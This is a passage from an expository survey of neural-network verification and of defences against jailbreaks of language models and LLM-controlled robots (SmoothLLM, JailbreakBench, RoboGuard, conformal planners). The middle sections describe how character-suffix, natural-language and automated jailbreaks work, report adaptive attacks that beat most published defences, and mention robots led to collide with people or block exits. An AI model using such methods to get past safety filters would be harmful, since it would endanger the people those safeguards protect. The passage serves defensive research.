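The other test used a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, which had to stay within 0.32 metres of a planned path to avoid obstacles. It started up to 5 centimetres off the path in each horizontal direction. Ivanov and colleagues divided this starting area into 16 small squares, and Verisig proved that the drone would stay within the limit from all of them. The proofs took about seven and a half hours in total for a flight of 30 control steps, partly because the network chose among eight fixed commands and Verisig had to follow every sequence of commands that could occur.

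Long runs are hard for another reason, which affects all tools of this kind. In the cruise control example, without the hills, suppose the gap from the target speed starts anywhere between −4 and 4 km/h. Each second, the controller corrects half the gap, so the first correction is between −2 and 2, and so is the new gap. But if a tool stores only the ranges of the gap and the correction, it doesn't record how one depends on the other. It then has to allow for a gap of 4 with a correction of +2, so its new range is −6 to 6. After ten seconds, the true gap is at most 0.004 km/h, but the computed limit is 231 km/h.

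Real tools lose only some of the links at each step, but the errors still build up. *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes* describes how converting between a format suited to the machine and one suited to the network loses links in every control cycle, until the result is useless. *Verisig*, however, reported no large errors in its experiments.

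*Verisig 2.0*, by Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, dropped the imaginary clock and used *Taylor models* for both the network and the machine. A Taylor model is a polynomial with an error band. For totals between −0.5 and 0.5, for example, the sigmoid is 0.5 + *x*/4, give or take 0.003. Since every quantity is now a formula in the starting state, the links between quantities are preserved from step to step, except in the error band. The tool also uses shrink wrapping, which absorbs the band back into the polynomial before it grows too wide. On ten benchmarks, Verisig 2.0 was more accurate than three other tools and up to 268 times faster than one of them. It can also run on many processors at once, so it can handle larger networks. *POLAR-Express* (2023) later reported the best speed and accuracy in a comparison with six other tools.

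### Larger networks

According to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), LipSDP, a semidefinite program, gives the tightest Lipschitz bounds of any polynomial-time method but is too slow for many of the deep and wide networks used in practice. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) speeds up LipSDP without changing its bounds by exploiting the many zeros in its matrices.

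The main alternative is *bound propagation*, which the CROWN family of tools uses. It bounds each ReLU between two straight lines and propagates these bounds through the network layer by layer. For an input between −1 and 1, for example, the ReLU never rises above the line (*x* + 1)/2. This takes little enough computation for large networks, and it works well when each pixel has a separate limit, but badly when the limit is on the total size of the change, as in LipSDP. The allowed images then form a ball, and bound propagation puts a box around the ball before drawing its lines. With *n* pixels, the corners of the box are √*n* times as far from the centre as the edge of the ball, which is 28 times as far for a digit image of 28 × 28 pixels.

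In *SDP-CROWN*, Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) use a semidefinite program to tighten the linear bounds used in bound propagation. They solved the program by hand for a general layer, so the tool needs only one extra variable per layer, while a full semidefinite method needs about *n*² for a layer of *n* units. For example, if (*x*₁, *x*₂) is at most 1 away from zero, the maximum of ReLU(*x*₁) + ReLU(*x*₂) is √2, or about 1.41. Bound propagation gives an upper bound of 1.71, and SDP-CROWN gives 1.41.

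Chiu and colleagues tested the tools on 200 images per network. The figures below are the share of images that the network labels correctly and for which the tool proves that no allowed change alters the label. The upper limit is the share that the network labels correctly and for which attacks found no allowed change that alters the label.

| Network | Upper limit | SDP-CROWN | α-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | Multiplying norms | LipSDP |
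|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit classifier | 54% | 32.5% | 1.5% | 41% | 29% | 30.5% |
| CNN-C (photographs) | 47% | 42.5% | 24.5% | 35.5% | 36.5% | 38.5% |
| ConvLarge (photographs) | 72.5% | 63.5% | 2.5% | 6% | 47.5% | too slow |

ConvLarge has about 65,000 units and 2.47 million parameters, whereas full semidefinite methods become impractical beyond about 10,000 units. SDP-CROWN took 73 seconds per image on ConvLarge, compared with 47 for α-CROWN, the plain bound-propagation tool, and 286 for GCP-CROWN, a more thorough version. On the small digit classifier, though, GCP-CROWN beat SDP-CROWN, and a full semidefinite program did much better than either, with 53%. The semidefinite program took about 18 minutes per image, compared with 2.5 seconds for SDP-CROWN.

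LipSDP does only one or two percentage points better here than simply multiplying norms, partly because Chiu and colleagues retrained every network to have a small product of norms, which left LipSDP little to improve. Because of this retraining, the 63.5% doesn't carry over to an ordinary network of the same size. The allowed change for ConvLarge was also tiny, equivalent to shifting one colour value of one pixel by 8 levels out of 255.

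## Defending language models and the robots they control

Language models have billions of parameters, far too many for LipSDP and similar methods to handle. A proof would also need an exact description of every harmful request, which nobody has. SmoothLLM, Robey's best-known defence for language models, only changes the model's input and selects from its outputs, without proving anything about the network.

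### SmoothLLM

Some jailbreaks add a string of odd characters to a harmful request. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, found that these strings are fragile. Randomly changing 10% of a string's characters could cut the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests for which a jailbreak works, to below 1%. An ordinary question usually still makes sense after a few typos. SmoothLLM exploits this difference in four steps:

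1. Make *N* copies of the prompt.
2. Change a random *q*% of the characters in each copy.
3. Send every copy to the model, and use a judge (a separate program) to label each response as harmful or safe.
4. Take the majority label and return a random response that has this label.

Suppose the jailbreak fails on each altered copy with probability α, independently of the others. The defence succeeds if at least half the copies get a safe response, and the probability of this is

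*P* = Σ C(*N*, *t*) × α^*t* × (1 − α)^(*N* − *t*)

*t* runs from *N*/2, rounded up, to *N*, and C(*N*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* copies out of *N*. With nine copies and α = 0.8, the defence succeeds 98% of the time. But voting helps only if α is above one half. With nine copies and α = 0.4, the defence succeeds 27% of the time, less often than with one copy.

To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assume that an attack fails exactly when at least *k* characters of its string have changed. Their average prompt for the model Llama 2 had 168 characters, 95 of them in the added string. Changing 10% of the prompt alters 16 characters, about nine of them in the string. If five changes are enough to break the attack, α is about 0.99. But a defender doesn't know *k*, and a jailbreak with no fragile string has no such *k*.

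The tests used Vicuna and Llama 2, two open models from 2023. Without a defence, a standard odd-character attack worked on 98% of requests to Vicuna and 51% of requests to Llama 2. With more than six copies and random replacement of characters, both rates fell below 1%. Even two copies cut the rates to 13.9% and 3.1%.

The defense requires *N* queries for every prompt, including harmless ones, and makes answers somewhat worse. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's score on a test of physical common sense fell from 76.7% to 70.3%, and Vicuna's fell from 77.4% to 71.9%. Robey and colleagues report that a variant avoided this loss on another test while giving similar protection. They describe it as answering the original prompt whenever the vote comes out safe. But the vote also comes out safe when the random changes have broken a jailbreak, and the original prompt would then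 produce the harmful answer. A variant that worked this way couldn't give the protection they report, so the description must contain a mistake.

SmoothLLM also depends on its judge. A perfect judge would make the copies unnecessary, since the system could withhold any harmful response, but real judges make mistakes. When the defence changed 20% of the characters, the model often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words and symbols, and the judge was liable to label this reply a successful jailbreak.

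The defence is weaker against jailbreaks in ordinary language, which don't depend on exact characters. It only halved the success rate of one such attack on Vicuna and GPT-4, although it cut the rate by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5. Robey and colleagues suggested paraphrasing the copies instead of adding typos. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) describes a similar defence that takes a vote across rewrites that keep the prompt's meaning. Robey, Wong and colleagues claimed the state of the art in the preprint of their own paper, but "improved robustness" in the journal version (2025).

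### What a low attack success rate is worth

You can compare two attack success rates only if the tests used the same requests, the same model settings and the same judge. If one judge counts a confused reply as harmful and another doesn't, the same defence gets two different scores. *JailbreakBench* (2024), by Chao, Debenedetti, Robey and colleagues including Pappas and Hassani, standardised all three with a fixed list of 100 harmful behaviours, common model settings and a common judge. It also provides a public leaderboard.

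A standard test makes scores comparable, but a defence can do well on known attacks and still fail against a new one. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time, although the majority were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. The team also ran a competition with more than 500 participants, who got past the defences in every scenario. An automated search succeeded 69% of the time on a subset of these scenarios.

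SmoothLLM was not among the 12, so the study doesn't show how well it would have held up. Robey and colleagues tried an adapted attack of their own, which worked no better than the ordinary one. But they generated the prompts by attacking a simplified imitation of SmoothLLM, then tried them on the real defence. Nasr and colleagues recommend a much harder test, with several kinds of attack, large computing budgets and human attackers who know how the defence works.

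Robey doesn't think any single defence is enough. In February 2025, MIT Technology Review reported his view that developers should wrap a model in several different but overlapping defences. If three filters each miss 10% of attacks, and their misses are independent, only 0.1% of attacks get past all three. But an attacker will look for prompts that all three miss. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported that their attacks still worked when they combined several guardrails, though they think filters are useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

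Robey has since worked on defences at other stages. ML Anthology's *Robey, Alexander* lists a 2025 paper on safety pretraining, which aims to make a model safer during its first and longest stage of training instead of correcting it afterwards. It also lists *Steering Dialogue Dynamics*, a 2026 paper with Hanjiang Hu and Changliu Liu on jailbreaks spread over several turns of a conversation. SmoothLLM handles only one prompt at a time. The 2026 title describes a conversation rather like a machine to be steered, which is closer to the control theory Robey trained in.

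### RoboGuard

In 2024, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues in the group also reported a 100% success rate in attacks on three robot systems controlled by language models. Training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests doesn't solve this problem, because whether a robot's action is harmful often depends on its surroundings. For example, a robot can usually drive to a doorway safely, but stopping there during a fire could kill someone.

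In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) present RoboGuard, a defence that checks a robot's plans before the robot carries them out. Its designer first writes general rules, which in the tests were to respect privacy, not to harm anyone physically and to avoid hazardous areas. RoboGuard then works in two stages.

In the first stage, a language model turns the rules into temporal logic constraints for the robot's current surroundings. It receives the rules, a list of the robot's functions and a map of places and objects, but never the user's instructions, so a jailbreak in those instructions can't reach it. If the map shows a person in region 2 and the robot could hit them by driving there, the rule against harming people might become "always not goto(region 2)". The model reasons through the rules one at a time, and RoboGuard joins the resulting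 constraints with "and".

The second stage uses no language model. A program translates the proposed plan into the same logic and checks it against the constraints. If the plan satisfies them, it goes ahead unchanged. If it violates them, a synthesis step produces a new plan that obeys them. Ravichandran and colleagues describe this new plan as staying as close as possible to the original, but the algorithm they print drops the original plan altogether and keeps only the safety constraints.

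They tested RoboGuard on a robot planner that used GPT-4o. There were seven harmful tasks, such as blocking an emergency exit or colliding with a person, each phrased in ten ways and tried in three kinds of simulated environment. That makes 210 trials for each type of attack:

| Attack | Success without RoboGuard | Success with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Fixed jailbreak template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
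| Automated jailbreak, prepared on the unguarded robot | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Automated jailbreak, prepared on the guarded robot | – | 2.5% |
| The same, with access to the map | – | 2.9% |
| The same, with access to the constraints | – | 3.8% |
| The same, with access to both | – | 5.2% |

RoboGuard let the robot complete all the safe tasks. The paper's headline figure of "below 3%" leaves out the two strongest attacks in the table. All four adapted attacks were versions of one method and used only 15 queries each, far fewer than Nasr and colleagues would ask for. A more determined attacker might succeed more than 5.2% of the time.

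On a real wheeled robot, the automated jailbreak worked for all 35 harmful prompts without RoboGuard and for none with it. By the calculation used for the clean test drives, 35 trials without a failure are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 8%. The robot also completed all ten safe tasks.

RoboGuard's proof covers only the second stage. It guarantees that the final plan satisfies the constraints whatever the user's prompt, so an unsafe plan gets through only if the constraints are wrong or incomplete. The protected model sometimes failed to identify a danger, such as the possible use of a hammer as a weapon. Step-by-step reasoning made such failures less common. In one set of office environments, removing it raised the attack success rate from 4.3% to 12.8%.

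A wrong map is just as serious. In one real-world run, a user told the robot to find a person and collide with them. The map was empty at first, so no constraints kept the robot from exploring. Once its sensors detected a person and added them to the map, RoboGuard created a constraint that blocked the collision. If the sensors had missed the person, RoboGuard would not have created the constraint. An attacker who can tamper with the map could also keep RoboGuard from creating it, and Ravichandran and colleagues say that preventing this requires separate protection for the robot's perception. They also note that temporal logic may be a poor fit where safety depends on the robot's physical motion, such as how quickly it can stop.

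### Robots that ask for help

A language model can also choose the wrong action when nobody is attacking it, so Kantaros's planners ask for help when the model is uncertain. The idea comes from KnowNo, a 2023 system by Ren, Dixit and colleagues at Princeton and Google. At each step, the language model scores every available action, and conformal prediction turns the scores into a set of candidate actions. The robot carries out the action if the set contains only one, and asks a person to choose if it contains several.

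The calibration data are missions with known correct plans. The error at each step is 1 minus the score the model gave to the correct action, and a mission's error is the largest of its step errors. Sorting the missions' errors gives the conformal bound, as it did for robustness scores. If the bound is 0.7 for a target of 90%, the set contains every action that scores above 0.3. The robot goes to the fridge if "go to the fridge" scores 0.8, but if that action scores 0.5 and "go to the drawer" scores 0.4, both are in the set and the robot asks. With at least 90% probability, the correct action is in the set at every step of a new mission.

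A planner could meet any target success rate by asking a person for help at every step, so the *help rate*, the share of steps at which the robot asks, matters as much as the success rate. Wang, Tong and colleagues (2023) reduced the help rate with a planner called HERACLEs, described in *Conformal Temporal Logic Planning using Large Language Models*. The user writes a mission as a temporal logic formula whose parts are tasks in plain English, such as "deliver a drink to the desk". A conventional planner picks the next task, and the language model only has to work out the steps for that task. If the model is uncertain, HERACLEs first looks for another task that would also advance the mission, and asks a person only if there is none.

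The team compared HERACLEs with KnowNo on 111 simulated missions, using two small open models:

| Target success rate | Model | HERACLEs' success rate | HERACLEs' help rate | KnowNo's help rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Llama 2 (13B) | 93.3% | 9% | 81% |
| 90% | Llama 3 (8B) | 91% | 20% | 67% |
| 95% | Llama 2 (13B) | 97.2% | 12% | 87% |
| 95% | Llama 3 (8B) | 98.1% | 24% | 71% |

The comparison favors HERACLEs a little, because its users have already done some of the work by writing the formula, while KnowNo gets the whole mission in plain English. When the team merged four deliveries into a single English task, HERACLEs' help rate rose from 10% to 85%, about the same as KnowNo's. A better model also lowers the help rate a lot. With GPT-3.5 and a 95% target, HERACLEs' rate was 2.6%.

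*ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to translate plain instructions into temporal logic formulas, which most people can't write. It builds each formula one piece at a time. It asks a model the same question several times and scores each answer by how often it appears, so it also works with commercial models whose scores aren't available. If more than one answer remains, it consults a second model and keeps only the answers in both models' sets. If there is still a choice to make, it asks the user. The team reports 99% correct translations with a user help rate of 0.378%. Consulting the second model cut the share of formulas that needed a person's help at least once from 36.5% to 4%.

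HERACLEs and ConformalNL2LTL both use language models as they come. In *CoFineLLM*, which appeared at a conference in 2026, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) instead train the model to need less help. They add a penalty to the usual training objective:

*loss* = *usual loss* + λ × max(0, *rival* − *threshold*)

The *rival* is the highest score of any wrong action, and the threshold is the score an action needs to enter the set. The penalty applies only when the correct action is already in the set, so the model first learns the correct action and then learns to rule out the others. Because training changes the scores, the method recalculates the threshold as it goes. An older conformal training method, designed for image classifiers, taught the model nothing because the untrained model was so confident in its wrong answers.

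The test used a one-billion-parameter model in a simple grid world with six possible actions. With a 95% target, the original model needed help at every step. Ordinary training cut the help rate to 12.7%, and CoFineLLM cut it to 9.7%, so most of the improvement came from ordinary training. The share of missions completed without help rose from 41.2% with ordinary training to 49.8% with CoFineLLM. CoFineLLM's benefit was proportionally larger with an 85% target, where it cut the help rate from ordinary training's 3.7% to 1.0%, and nearly vanished with a 96% target.

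All these planners protect against accidental errors rather than attacks. Their guarantees assume that new missions resemble the calibration missions and, for HERACLEs, that the person helping the robot answers its questions correctly. An attacker can violate both assumptions by choosing an unusual mission and then lying in response to the robot's questions. A more basic problem is that a plan counts as correct if it does what the user asked. If the user wants the robot to block a fire exit, a 95% success rate makes the robot more dangerous. RoboGuard could stop that plan, but it would let the robot bring a visitor the wrong drink, because no safety rule forbids it. A robot that takes instructions from strangers needs both kinds of protection, and none of these papers tests them together.
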